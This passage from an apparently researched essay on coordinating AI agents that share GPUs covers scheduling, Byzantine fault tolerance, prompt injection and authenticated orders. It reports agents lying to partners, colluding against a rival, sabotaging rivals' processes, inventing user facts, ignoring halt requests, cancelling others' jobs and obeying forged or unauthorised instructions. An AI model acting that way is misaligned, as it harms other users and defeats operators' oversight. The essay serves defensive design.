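jobs. Seven at A and two at B would complete eight. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, mostly chose the smaller server and completed 4.9.

If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two in three chance of success at A and is certain to succeed at B, so selfishness doesn't explain the crowding.

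The agents had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. With no random number, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 6 jobs. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number, without explaining what it was for, the average rose to 7.25. When all nine agents had the same number, the average was 5.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time in all three cases.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a limit for identical agents that choose independently. If N agents each pick one of K targets, the chance that they all pick different ones is at most

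(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Three agents that each want one of 12 GPUs would collide nearly a quarter of the time, even if they chose at random. A coordinator that hands out GPUs in alphabetical order avoids these collisions.

Similar behaviour can overload the queue itself. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They wrote programs that asked for access 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. *HiveMind* (2026) reports a smaller case from ordinary use, in which 11 agents shared one account with a model provider and competed for its rate limits. The agents that failed had used about 135,000 tokens. The paper's remedy is a program between the agents and the provider that decides which requests to let through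 and when.

### Agents that wait for each other

Agents that need several resources at once can also block one another. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used the dining philosophers problem, in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat, so if all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. Agents that each hold one GPU and wait for a second are stuck in the same way.

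When all five acted at once without messages, the rate of deadlock was:

| Player | Deadlock |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |

With 20 or 30 games per player, GPT-5.2's result isn't clearly different from chance. But GPT-5.2 served 0.45 meals per step, compared with 0.30 for random players, a difference that deadlock alone doesn't show.

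One round of messages barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still deadlocked in 87 percent of games. Three rounds eliminated deadlock across 20 games, as did a paragraph telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. These are older models, but the ordering rule is a standard method that doesn't depend on a model's ability. A coordinator can avoid deadlock by granting an agent either all the GPUs it needs or none in a single decision.

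### A stock that grows back

GovSim tests restraint over a longer period. Five agents share a resource such as a fishery, which partly recovers every month. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains, each agent privately decides how much to take, and the stock shrinks if together they take more than it can replace. In the original study, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents that couldn't communicate overused it by 22 percent. Asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did prolonged survival by four months.

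Yuan and colleagues later raised the total catch from 207 to 400 by having agents use their roles to work out how to divide the labour, instead of predicting what the others would do. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote their own rules and could fine or expel members. This raised the survival of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to feed all five agents.

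The comparison with compute is loose, because heavy use of GPUs today doesn't reduce the GPU hours available tomorrow. A fixed token budget is a closer match, because tokens that one agent wastes early in the night are no longer available to the others.

### Harm without a planted liar

None of the agents in *Worse Together* were instructed to lie or do damage, so the study can't show how much harm a Byzantine agent would add to what ordinary agents already do to one another. Cancelling a job takes one simulated minute and destroys its progress. If Omar's agent were Byzantine, it could wait until the last hour of the night and cancel the other users' 52 jobs. This would work even if every other agent were honest, because an agent can cancel other users' jobs without any other agent's agreement.

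Even so, a judge model found that agents had invented facts about a user in 58 percent of Opus 5 team runs and 53 percent of Sonnet 5 team runs in the group orders and bookings.

Agents can also shut out a rival within the rules. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents A, B and C compete for one GPU. Each job has a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and only the first 20 hours are cheap. An agent that finishes a stage can move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials A used this power, always for C and never for B. When it was free to use, A and C tended to promote each other:

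| | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes | Complete jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queue | First stage | First stage | First stage | 0 |
| A and C promote each other | Both stages | Nothing | Both stages | 2 |

In the ordinary queue, the three first stages take 18 hours and nobody can afford the second stage at the higher price. The alliance completes more jobs than the ordinary queue, but it leaves B worse off. A fee of $80 per promotion made lasting alliances less common. In some trials, A saw no profit in promoting C but did it anyway, and gave this reason: "This introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me".

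In another of these experiments, one agent knew the value of each square on a map and reported the values to a partner that couldn't check them. Its instructions ranked the team's score above its own and didn't mention lying. Of its 128 reports, 72 were false. In one round, it described a square worth 2 as worth 0, and a square worth 1 as worth 2. The partner took the square worth 1, and the informed agent took the square worth 2. The team's total was the same as it would have been with honest reports, so the lie shows only in the individual scores. Huang and colleagues call the false reports strategic, although some may have been mistakes.

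*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies something closer to a false report of need. Agents systematically overstated their confidence when their statements helped decide what they received. They exaggerated much less under scoring rules that reward honesty, provided they had help calculating the payoff from each report. The paper's guarantees don't cover agents that collude or expect benefits from outside the system.

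Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks, and they openly sabotaged one another. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised code as another agent's work. These agents are Byzantine under the theorems' definition, even though each was trying to complete its assignment. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

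None of these experiments places a deliberate liar among agents that compete for compute. In the closest test, also by Anthropic, an agent makes decisions such as which route to take using reports from four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. The agent could catch the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report eventually contradicted the others. A coordinator that hears about an agent's need for compute only from that agent has no other report to check it against.

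## Experiments: agents given orders that falsely claim to come from the coordinator

If C poses as the coordinator and tells B to release GPUs 3 to 6, the attack succeeds only if B obeys. A conventional program would ignore the message unless it arrived as a command in the right format. An agent built on a language model may obey a message that merely sounds official, because it reads its instructions, its data and other agents' messages as one stream of text.

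### One stream of text

Developers tag each piece of text to show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. But *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. A database can treat a customer's entry purely as data, whereas a model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Attackers exploit this through *prompt injection*, placing instructions in material the model is only supposed to read.

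Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models tell sources apart. They trained a classifier to predict which tag surrounded a passage from a model's internal activity. Each training passage appeared in all the tags, so the classifier couldn't rely on wording. They then tested it on a conversation that included reasoning by gpt-oss-20b. The classifier assigned the reasoning tag an average probability of 85 percent on that text, and this didn't change when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 percent for the texts that models confused least with a trusted source to 70 percent for those they confused most.

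A message written in the coordinator's usual style could gain some of the coordinator's authority in the same way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to misplaced trust in whoever gave the instructions.

### Forged permission and ordinary requests

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested forged permission directly. Agents were instructed to repair software without changing its tests, but no correct repair could pass one of them. In some runs, a message falsely claimed that someone in charge had authorised changing that test. In others, the agents learned only that another agent had changed it, with or without being punished. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent changed the test, across three combinations of instructions and tools.

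| Model | Forged permission | Another agent's example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 18 | 0 of 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 14 | 0 of 30 |

These numbers are too small to rank the models, but all three violations followed a claim of authority. GPT-5.6 Sol committed two, both when it had unrestricted tools, and none in the seven runs where it had to write out each change as a formal patch. Gemini committed the third and reversed its change on the next turn.

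Agents may be more likely to follow a less dramatic message. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, had 16 models carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and other apps. The user set a requirement, such as a particular password, and someone else then asked for a different one. When the message reached them, agents followed these unauthorised requests 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for instructions planted in records.

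Claude Fable 5.1, which had rejected every forged permission in Zhang's test, obeyed planted instructions in 0.3 percent of all runs here but unauthorised requests in 35.6 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 1.0 and 18.9 percent. The models apparently don't recognise a polite request to change one detail of the task as an attack. If so, C might have more success asking B to manage with two GPUs tonight than claiming that the coordinator had withdrawn all four.

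The agents in this study had instructions never to ask anyone for confirmation, which probably raised the rates. The senders were also simulated people, not other agents, and did not claim to speak for anyone else. Agents acted on similar shares of requests from family members (40 percent), coworkers or managers (44 percent) and friends (48 percent).

### How much the sender's name adds

Studies that vary the supposed sender reach different results. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found that 17 of 18 models carried out a harmful request made directly, 15 did so when it came from a retrieved document, and all 18 did so when it came from another agent. Only one more model complied with another agent than with a direct request. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

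In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models answered questions after reading a wrong draft. Without a draft, GPT-4o-mini gave up a correct answer in 1.6 percent of cases. The wrong draft raised this to 26.6 percent when it supposedly came from a teammate, 25.0 percent when it came from an unverified tool, and 28.1 percent when it had no stated source, so the label made little difference.

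Rank can still affect how carefully an agent checks. In *EAIR* (2026), reviewing agents received the same wrong conclusion from one of four supposed colleagues. Over 120 episodes per colleague, reviewers opened 140 evidence records when the colleague was a vice-president who controlled their staffing, and 178 to 182 when it was a lawyer, an intern or an agent with no title. Since reviewers deferred no more to the lawyer than to the intern, power over the reviewer may matter more than professional standing.

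Labels also influence which agents a model consults. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave a lead agent four helpers, one with a harmful goal. Labels showed which helpers supposedly belonged to the lead's own model family. Reversing these labels nearly tripled how often the lead obtained the harmful helper's advice. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of three defences. However, the experiment tested trust in helpers, and a coordinator's agents can't ignore who sent an order.

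*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tests something closer to a relayed order. One agent tried to get another to approve requests and sometimes made false claims, such as that it was forwarding a "binding compliance override" from a data protection officer. The second agent approved in 40 to 44 percent of conversations that contained a false claim and in 27 percent of those that didn't. The first agent chose when to lie, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the conversations.

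An agent can also check identity in one channel but not in another. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone posed as an agent's owner. The agent noticed the wrong user ID in the channel where it knew the owner, but in a new channel it accepted the same impostor and followed their instructions.

### A model can't verify a signature by reading about it

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated what an agent requests from what its tools carry out. Agents handling tasks such as paying an expense claim received a message saying that the claim had been approved, along with a description of the proof. In the trials below, the proof was invalid, and a conventional program checked it before acting.

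| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column contains zeros because the program is designed to reject every invalid proof. The middle column shows what could have happened without the program.

In a separate test, information about the sender changed the models' behaviour without making them better at spotting false claims. Llama asked for the action on 98.3 percent of false claims, whether they were unsigned or came with a verified identity. A verified identity lowered Nemotron's rate from 50 percent to zero on false claims, but lowered it by even more on true ones. When the message carried irrelevant technical details instead, Nemotron asked for the action on 83.3 percent of claims, whether true or false.

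Models can use some information that is visible in the text, such as a date. An out-of-date proof lowered GPT-5.4's request rate by 73 points, but Llama's by only 3. Checking a signature, however, requires a calculation using the exact message and the right public key.

Agents can also be too cautious. When two of three signers had to approve, Claude Sonnet 5 requested only 0.8 percent of the justified actions. If a coordinator relied on such an agent to release GPUs, the agent would ignore forged orders but also nearly all genuine ones.

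### Checking a "release your GPUs" order outside the model

David C recommends conventional safeguards that limit what a system can do, because nobody can reliably keep hostile text away from a model. For B, this means a small checking program between the network and the model, and a second check in the scheduler, the program that starts and stops jobs on the GPUs. They would handle C's forged order as follows:

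1. The checking program accepts orders only in a fixed format, which states the recipient, grant, GPUs, order number and expiry time. It passes any other text to the model as an ordinary message from its actual sender.
2. It checks that at least two different replicas have signed exactly those details. Two signatures from the same replica count as one.
3. It checks that the order hasn't expired and that its number is higher than that of the last order it accepted.
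4. It checks that the coordinator's rules permit this withdrawal and that the order concerns B's current grant.
5. If every check succeeds, it tells the model to save its work. Otherwise it discards the order and records the attempt.
6. The scheduler repeats the checks itself. If they succeed, it ends the grant at the stated time, whether or not B has finished saving.

C's message fails at step 1 if it is plain text and at step 2 if C puts it in the right format. The table shows what happens to other attempts.

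| What C sends to B | Result |
|---|---|
| An order signed with C's own key | Fails, because C isn't a replica |
| An order signed with one stolen replica key | Fails, because it needs two |
| A copy of an old, genuine order | Fails, because its number is too low |
| A genuine order to A, with B's name put in | Fails, because the signatures no longer match |
| An order that two replicas have wrongly signed | Succeeds if B's grant and the rules allow it |

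If B can give up its GPUs at any time, a deceived model could still send the scheduler a real release request signed with B's key, and C would get the GPUs without forging anything. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without a privilege tricks it into using its own. The scheduler can prevent this by accepting an early release only with a valid order from the coordinator or evidence that B's job has ended. This rule wastes some compute when an honest agent has another reason to stop early, unless its user can approve the release.

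The scheduler also has to enforce genuine orders. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents a request to halt in the middle of a task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of runs. The two OpenAI models acknowledged the request every time it appeared in the conversation, and never when it appeared in a command's output, but finished the task either way. A program outside the model, set to end the run when the request arrived, did so in all 120 runs across six models. Newer models may obey more often, but a coordinator that has promised GPUs 3 to 6 to someone else at noon must be able to free them by then even if the agent using them doesn't stop.

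### What the checks restore, and what gets past them

These checks restore the assumption behind the signed-message theorems, that nobody can forge a message from an honest replica. Zhu and colleagues call the smallest group of signers that can authorise an action its *authority cut*. The cut for withdrawing B's grant is two replicas, so the one Byzantine replica the design tolerates can't withdraw it alone. This protection holds only if the replicas' keys are separately controlled, honest replicas don't sign false orders, and no agent can bypass the scheduler.

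The checks don't establish that an order is justified. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, every false approval went through when enough signers were compromised, and none did when there were too few. Only Llama was tested, after other models had failed the entry conditions, but the part of the result produced by the program doesn't depend on the model. Honest signers can also approve an unjustified order. If A persuades the replicas that its job is urgent and they withdraw B's grant, the order has the required number of genuine signatures and full permission.

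*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises a central certificate authority could impersonate agents across a whole fleet. If B's checking program trusted any certificate from that authority, the attacker could issue certificates for two made-up replicas and sign orders as both. The program can prevent this by storing the four replicas' public keys and accepting no others, but the operator must then update every agent when a replica changes its key.

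B's model can still do harm within its own permissions. A message that can't end B's grant might still persuade B to delete its saved results or ask for fewer GPUs tomorrow. David C cites the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party while it does so. B could then read C's messages but couldn't delete files in response to them. The rule is hard to apply when agents work together, because B may need its full privileges to act on a colleague's legitimate suggestion.

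### What agent protocols provide

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to give agents from different companies a common way to identify one another. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that gives its name, skills, address and the authentication methods it accepts. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) explains that version 1.0 makes both authentication and card signatures optional. A signature can show who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but a correctly signed card may still describe skills the agent doesn't have.

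A search of 36.1 million internet domains found only 310 valid agent cards, though such a search misses agents on private networks. Two reviewers judged 27 of the cards suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained instructions for other agents to make its own agent their top recommendation for certain tasks. When nine language models inspected 260 artificial cards with planted attacks, the best model caught 92.3 percent and the worst 25.8 percent.

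A signed card also doesn't authenticate later orders. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) explains that in A2A, servers prove their identity with certificates, and clients send credentials with each call, separately from the message itself. If C calls B and writes "the coordinator orders you to stop", the credentials identify C as the sender. B is safe if its software uses that identity, but not if it passes only the text to the model. If C forwards a genuine order, C's credentials can't confirm that it came from the coordinator, so the order needs its own signatures.

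Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists tokens, signed by a trusted identity provider, that carry an agent's ID, the issuer and an expiry time. If B's token lasts ten minutes, a thief can use a copy for at most that long. However, B can't renew the token while the provider is down. Connections are further protected if both sides must prove that they hold a private key, because a copied certificate is useless without the key.

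Two proposals add protections that optional card signatures don't provide. *InterSAGE* (2026) would have a central registry sign an identity card that states the most an agent may ever do. A scheduler could then refuse a cancellation from any agent whose card doesn't allow it, but the registry becomes a target. *PCM* (2026) gives agents no signing keys. A separate service observes an agent's tool use and signs a record of it, and the recipient classes each claim as proven, unproven or failed. Such a record could prove that A ran a test job on two GPUs, but A's claim that tomorrow's job needs ten would be classed as unproven.

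## Deployed coordinators and incident reports

Kubernetes and Slurm, two widely used systems for sharing clusters, don't run Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols. Both keep working when some of the machines that control them crash, but they aren't designed to handle false messages from those machines. They rely on authentication, permissions and quotas to guard against dishonest clients.

### How many failures Kubernetes survives

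Kubernetes is an open-source system that decides which machine in a cluster runs which program. It starts programs in units called pods. A pod's allocation of four GPUs is similar to a grant, but doesn't expire by default. Clients send their requests to an API server, which keeps all the cluster's data in etcd. Kubernetes developers recommend running etcd on five machines.

These machines, called members, use the Raft protocol, in which a leader proposes changes and a majority of members must store each one. The table combines the failure limits in etcd's *FAQ* with the 3f + 1 rule.

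| Members | Majority | Crashes that etcd tolerates | Liars that PBFT would tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

etcd tolerates no liars at any size. With four members its majority is three, the same as PBFT's quorum, but the leader alone counts the votes, and a client believes whichever member answers it. A Byzantine leader could tell both A and B that they have GPU 3 without consulting anyone. TiKV's *Byzantine Failure*, a page by the developers of a distributed database, lists etcd among the systems that can't withstand such members.

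If most etcd members fail, Kubernetes can't start new pods, but those already running may continue. Like the four-replica coordinator without a quorum, it gives up liveness to protect safety. An outage wastes less compute than it would with short grants, because running jobs keep their GPUs.

### Slurm's single controller and shared key

Slurm's backup controllers take over in a fixed order, as SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* explains, and the controllers don't vote. They all read the same files on shared storage to find out which jobs are queued or running. The active controller saves its changes every five seconds by default, so a crash can erase the most recent ones. A controller that starts without access to these files cancels all queued and running jobs.

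Slurm authenticates every message between its components, but its default method, MUNGE, uses one secret key for the whole cluster. According to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, the key must be on every machine that runs the controller, the accounting database or jobs, and on every machine from which users submit work. The same key creates and checks credentials, so anyone who copies it from one of these machines can pose as any user. SchedMD warns that users with full control of their own machine could read the key and run jobs as the cluster's administrator.

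This is much weaker than the scheme in which B's checking program requires signatures from two replicas. It suits a cluster whose operator controls every machine, but an agent with administrator rights on a machine that holds the key could forge any order. Operators can prevent this by having agents submit jobs from a login machine without those rights. Slurm also supports signed tokens for messages from clients to the server, so an agent's own machine doesn't need the cluster key.

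### Permissions, quotas and isolation

Authentication identifies the client, and permissions limit what it can do. According to SchedMD's *scancel* manual, ordinary users can cancel only their own jobs, while administrators, operators and account coordinators can also cancel other people's. In Slurm, an account coordinator is a person who manages a group's account, and SchedMD's *User Permissions* advises giving this role only to someone trusted.

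When Slurm cancels a job, it sends the job's processes a signal to stop, waits for a set time and then kills any that remain. An agent therefore can't keep its GPUs by ignoring the signal. However, Slurm doesn't by itself stop users from logging in to machines that it has assigned to someone else. Operators have to install a separate module to block these logins, and a script to kill processes that users started outside Slurm.

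Kubernetes divides a cluster into *namespaces*, and administrators can restrict each user or program to its own. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* calls authorization the most important form of isolation between users of the control software, because anyone who can change other people's settings can switch off the remaining protections. By default, any pod can contact any other, and the traffic isn't encrypted. C could therefore send B a false order directly, unless the operator blocks the connection or B checks signatures.

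Neither system can verify how much compute an agent needs, but both can limit how much it gets. In Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, an administrator can, for example, limit a namespace to four GPUs, and Kubernetes rejects any request that would exceed the limit. If the quotas add up to more than the pool, the first to ask gets the GPUs. Suppose A, B and C run jobs that use one GPU each, and C asks last:

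| Rule | A gets | B gets | C gets | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness, honest requests | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Quota of 4 each, honest requests | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Quota of 6 each, honest requests | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Quota of 6 each, A asks for 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The smaller quota reserves four GPUs for C but can leave others idle. The larger one lets C use what A and B don't need, but A's false request leaves C with four fewer GPUs, twice the loss under max-min fairness. If B also asked for six, C would get none. Lowering A's quota afterwards wouldn't help C immediately, because a new quota doesn't affect existing pods.

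Slurm's limits can apply to a job, a user or a whole account. An account limit also covers a user who submits work under several names, provided that all the names belong to that account. But SchedMD's *Resource Limits* shows several ways in which a limit can fail to do what the operator intended:

- Slurm doesn't enforce limits on users and accounts until an administrator switches enforcement on.
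- A limit on one model of GPU doesn't apply to requests that name no model. A user limited to one Tesla GPU can ask for "two GPUs" and receive two Teslas. Operators can close this gap with a script that rejects such requests.
- When an account has used up its allowance of GPU-minutes, Slurm kills all of that account's running GPU jobs. One wasteful agent can therefore destroy its colleagues' work. A "safe" setting prevents this by starting a job only if the remaining allowance covers it to the end.

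Quotas also don't protect against an agent that breaks out of its container and takes over the host machine. AWS's guide *Tenant Isolation* describes the whole cluster as the only strong security boundary in Kubernetes. Kubernetes' developers suggest running untrusted code in virtual machines and, in extreme cases, giving each client a separate cluster. Separate clusters keep hostile agents apart, but the main reason to share a pool is to let agents use each other's idle GPUs, and separate clusters prevent that.

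### Why most operators do without Byzantine protocols

Engineers first used Byzantine agreement in the controls of aircraft and spacecraft, where a wrong decision can kill people. Lianza and Snook explain in *A Byzantine failure in the real world* that these systems must respond within strict time limits. Their designers therefore built the agreement protocol into the application, which makes the protocol hard to reuse in a general store such as etcd. Blockchains such as Cosmos run Byzantine protocols because their replicas belong to owners who don't trust one another.

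A company that owns its whole cluster gains less from Byzantine fault tolerance. To tolerate two faulty machines, it would need seven machines instead of five, and the replicas would exchange more messages. TiKV's developers expect a system without Byzantine tolerance to be faster in almost every case. The slowdown may not matter for compute grants that last an hour, since Castro and Liskov's protocol added only milliseconds to each operation.

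Complexity is the stronger objection. Lianza and Snook argue that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complicated one that is hard to implement and debug. A fault in etcd partly supports them. In 2022, it led the maintainers to advise against using versions 3.5.0 to 3.5.2 in production. Kubermatic's *Monitoring Etcd Ring and Replacing Corrupted Members* describes how killing the etcd process under heavy load occasionally left some members without changes that the group had already approved. Developers made this mistake in an ordinary protocol, and a more complex one would give them more opportunities for error.

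The same fault also shows why someone might want Byzantine tolerance. The affected members kept running with incomplete data, so one of them might have reported GPU 3 as free when B was using it. A Byzantine design would have protected the client from a single member's wrong answer, but every member ran the same software, so the fault could have affected more than f of them.

etcd has a cheaper safeguard for such cases. A member can compare its data with that of the others when it starts, and the leader can repeat the comparison while the cluster is running. etcd's *Data Corruption* explains how to switch these checks on. They can detect accidental differences, but a lying member could report whatever data the others expect.

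Even a Byzantine protocol would give little protection if the replicas were AI agents that could coordinate. Such a protocol can tolerate faults in up to about one third of its replicas, but about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an unauthorised collective action in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR.

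### Cloudflare's outage of November 2020

On 2 November 2020, a network switch at Cloudflare partly failed for six minutes, and the company's customers had trouble with its dashboard and programming interface (API) for six hours and 33 minutes. At the worst moments, a quarter of API requests failed and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal. Cloudflare's worldwide network, which delivers its customers' websites, was not affected. Lianza and Snook give the sequence:

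| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:43 | The switch starts to lose some of its traffic. Its twin doesn't take over, because the connected servers still see a working link. |
| 14:44 | An etcd cluster loses a reliable connection between two of its three members and stops accepting changes. |
| 14:45 | Two database clusters can no longer report through etcd that their main databases are healthy. The management software promotes a copy to replace each one. |
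| About 14:49 | The switch recovers without help. |
| 21:20 | Engineers have a rebuilt copy of the most heavily used database, and service returns to normal. |

Node 3 was etcd's leader, but node 1 couldn't reach it reliably, treated it as failed and called an election. Node 2 could still reach node 3 and voted for it, so node 1 called another election, and the elections repeated until the switch recovered. Raft accepts no changes during an election.

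The long outage had a different cause, a defect in the management software that made it rebuild all of a database's local copies when it promoted a new main database. One database, used to authenticate users, needed a copy to handle part of the load. Without it, the new main database was overwhelmed for hours. Engineers reduced the load and sent some requests to copies in another data centre, which helped the API but at first made the dashboard worse.

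Lianza and Snook called this a Byzantine fault because the members had conflicting views of which machines were working. They later added a postscript, after other engineers pointed out that it was an omission fault, since messages were missing but no member had sent false ones. The correction matters because a system can tolerate omission faults without a Byzantine protocol.

PBFT would probably have kept the store working, though it would have needed a fourth machine. One replica can't force a change of leader when f = 1, so node 1's repeated requests for one would have had no effect. Raft can also avoid this failure, with only three machines, by adding a step called PreVote. Before starting an election, a member checks whether the others would vote for it, and any member still receiving messages from the leader rejects the request. Node 2 would have rejected node 1's request, and nodes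 2 and 3 could have continued as a majority.

Either change would probably have prevented this outage by keeping etcd available, but neither would have fixed the defect in the database software. If a main database had really failed that day, the promotion and the hours of rebuilding would still have followed.

Timing also contributed to the incident. Cloudflare had been proud that its software could promote a new database within a minute, but in this incident the old one was healthy and the fault lasted only six minutes. Lianza and Snook concluded that for at least one database "the cure may be worse than the disease", and the company changed the setting immediately. A coordinator that takes GPUs from a silent agent faces the same trade-off between recovering quickly and disrupting a healthy participant over a brief fault.

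### One agent cancels two others' runs

In a June 2026 post, a user described three research agents that shared a GPU cluster, one of which had cancelled the other two agents' runs. This post is the only source for the account.

As the user describes it, the fault was that the agent had too much permission, not that a theorem about agreement failed. The agent had valid credentials and didn't forge a message, and the scheduler carried out a request that the agent was allowed to make.

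The user didn't name the scheduler. If it was Slurm, giving each agent its own ordinary user account would have prevented the agents from cancelling each other's jobs, but if all three shared a login, Slurm would have treated each of them as the owner of every job. Separate identities therefore matter even when all the agents work for one person. In Kubernetes, the operator could give each agent its own namespace and no rights in the others.

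We can't estimate from this case how often agents cancel one another's work. That would require a count of all the occasions on which agents shared a cluster, including the uneventful ones. People are more likely to publish surprising failures than uneventful runs, which makes failures look more common than they are. But failures may also go unreported, because some users don't notice why a job stopped or companies keep their incidents private. *Worse Together* could calculate rates because it recorded every run, but it deliberately gave the agents too few tokens for their jobs.

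A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. After the fault in etcd version 3.5, its maintainers knew of no user who had reported corrupted data in production. They also noted that no users had switched on the experimental feature that detects corruption.

### Replacing negotiation with locks

Operators can prevent many conflicts by having a separate program, like the one in *HiveMind*, allocate compute instead of leaving it to the agents' conversation. For GPUs, etcd already provides most of what such a program needs. Jepsen, which tests distributed databases, describes etcd's renewable leases and its locks, which depend on a lease and can be held by only one client at a time.

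If B wants GPU 3, the allocation program requests the lock for that GPU, and etcd grants it only if nobody else holds it. If B crashes, it stops renewing its lease, and the lock becomes available when the lease runs out. If etcd has an outage, its new leader extends all leases so that B doesn't lose the GPU because of the outage, but a crashed agent may also keep its lock for longer.

The lock is only a record in etcd, which cannot stop C from using GPU 3 without it. The machine that holds the GPU has to check grant numbers, as in Kleppmann's scheme. etcd gives every change to its data a higher number than the last, so the operator can use the number of the change that gave B the lock as B's grant number.

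The agents shouldn't have direct access to the etcd cluster that Kubernetes uses, because Kubernetes' developers consider such access equivalent to full control of the Kubernetes cluster. Keeping the locks in a separate etcd cluster avoids this risk.

Locks also don't make the division fair. Agent A could take all 12 GPUs before the others ask, so the allocation program needs a quota for each agent. It also needs a maximum holding time, because an agent can keep renewing a lease on a GPU it isn't using.
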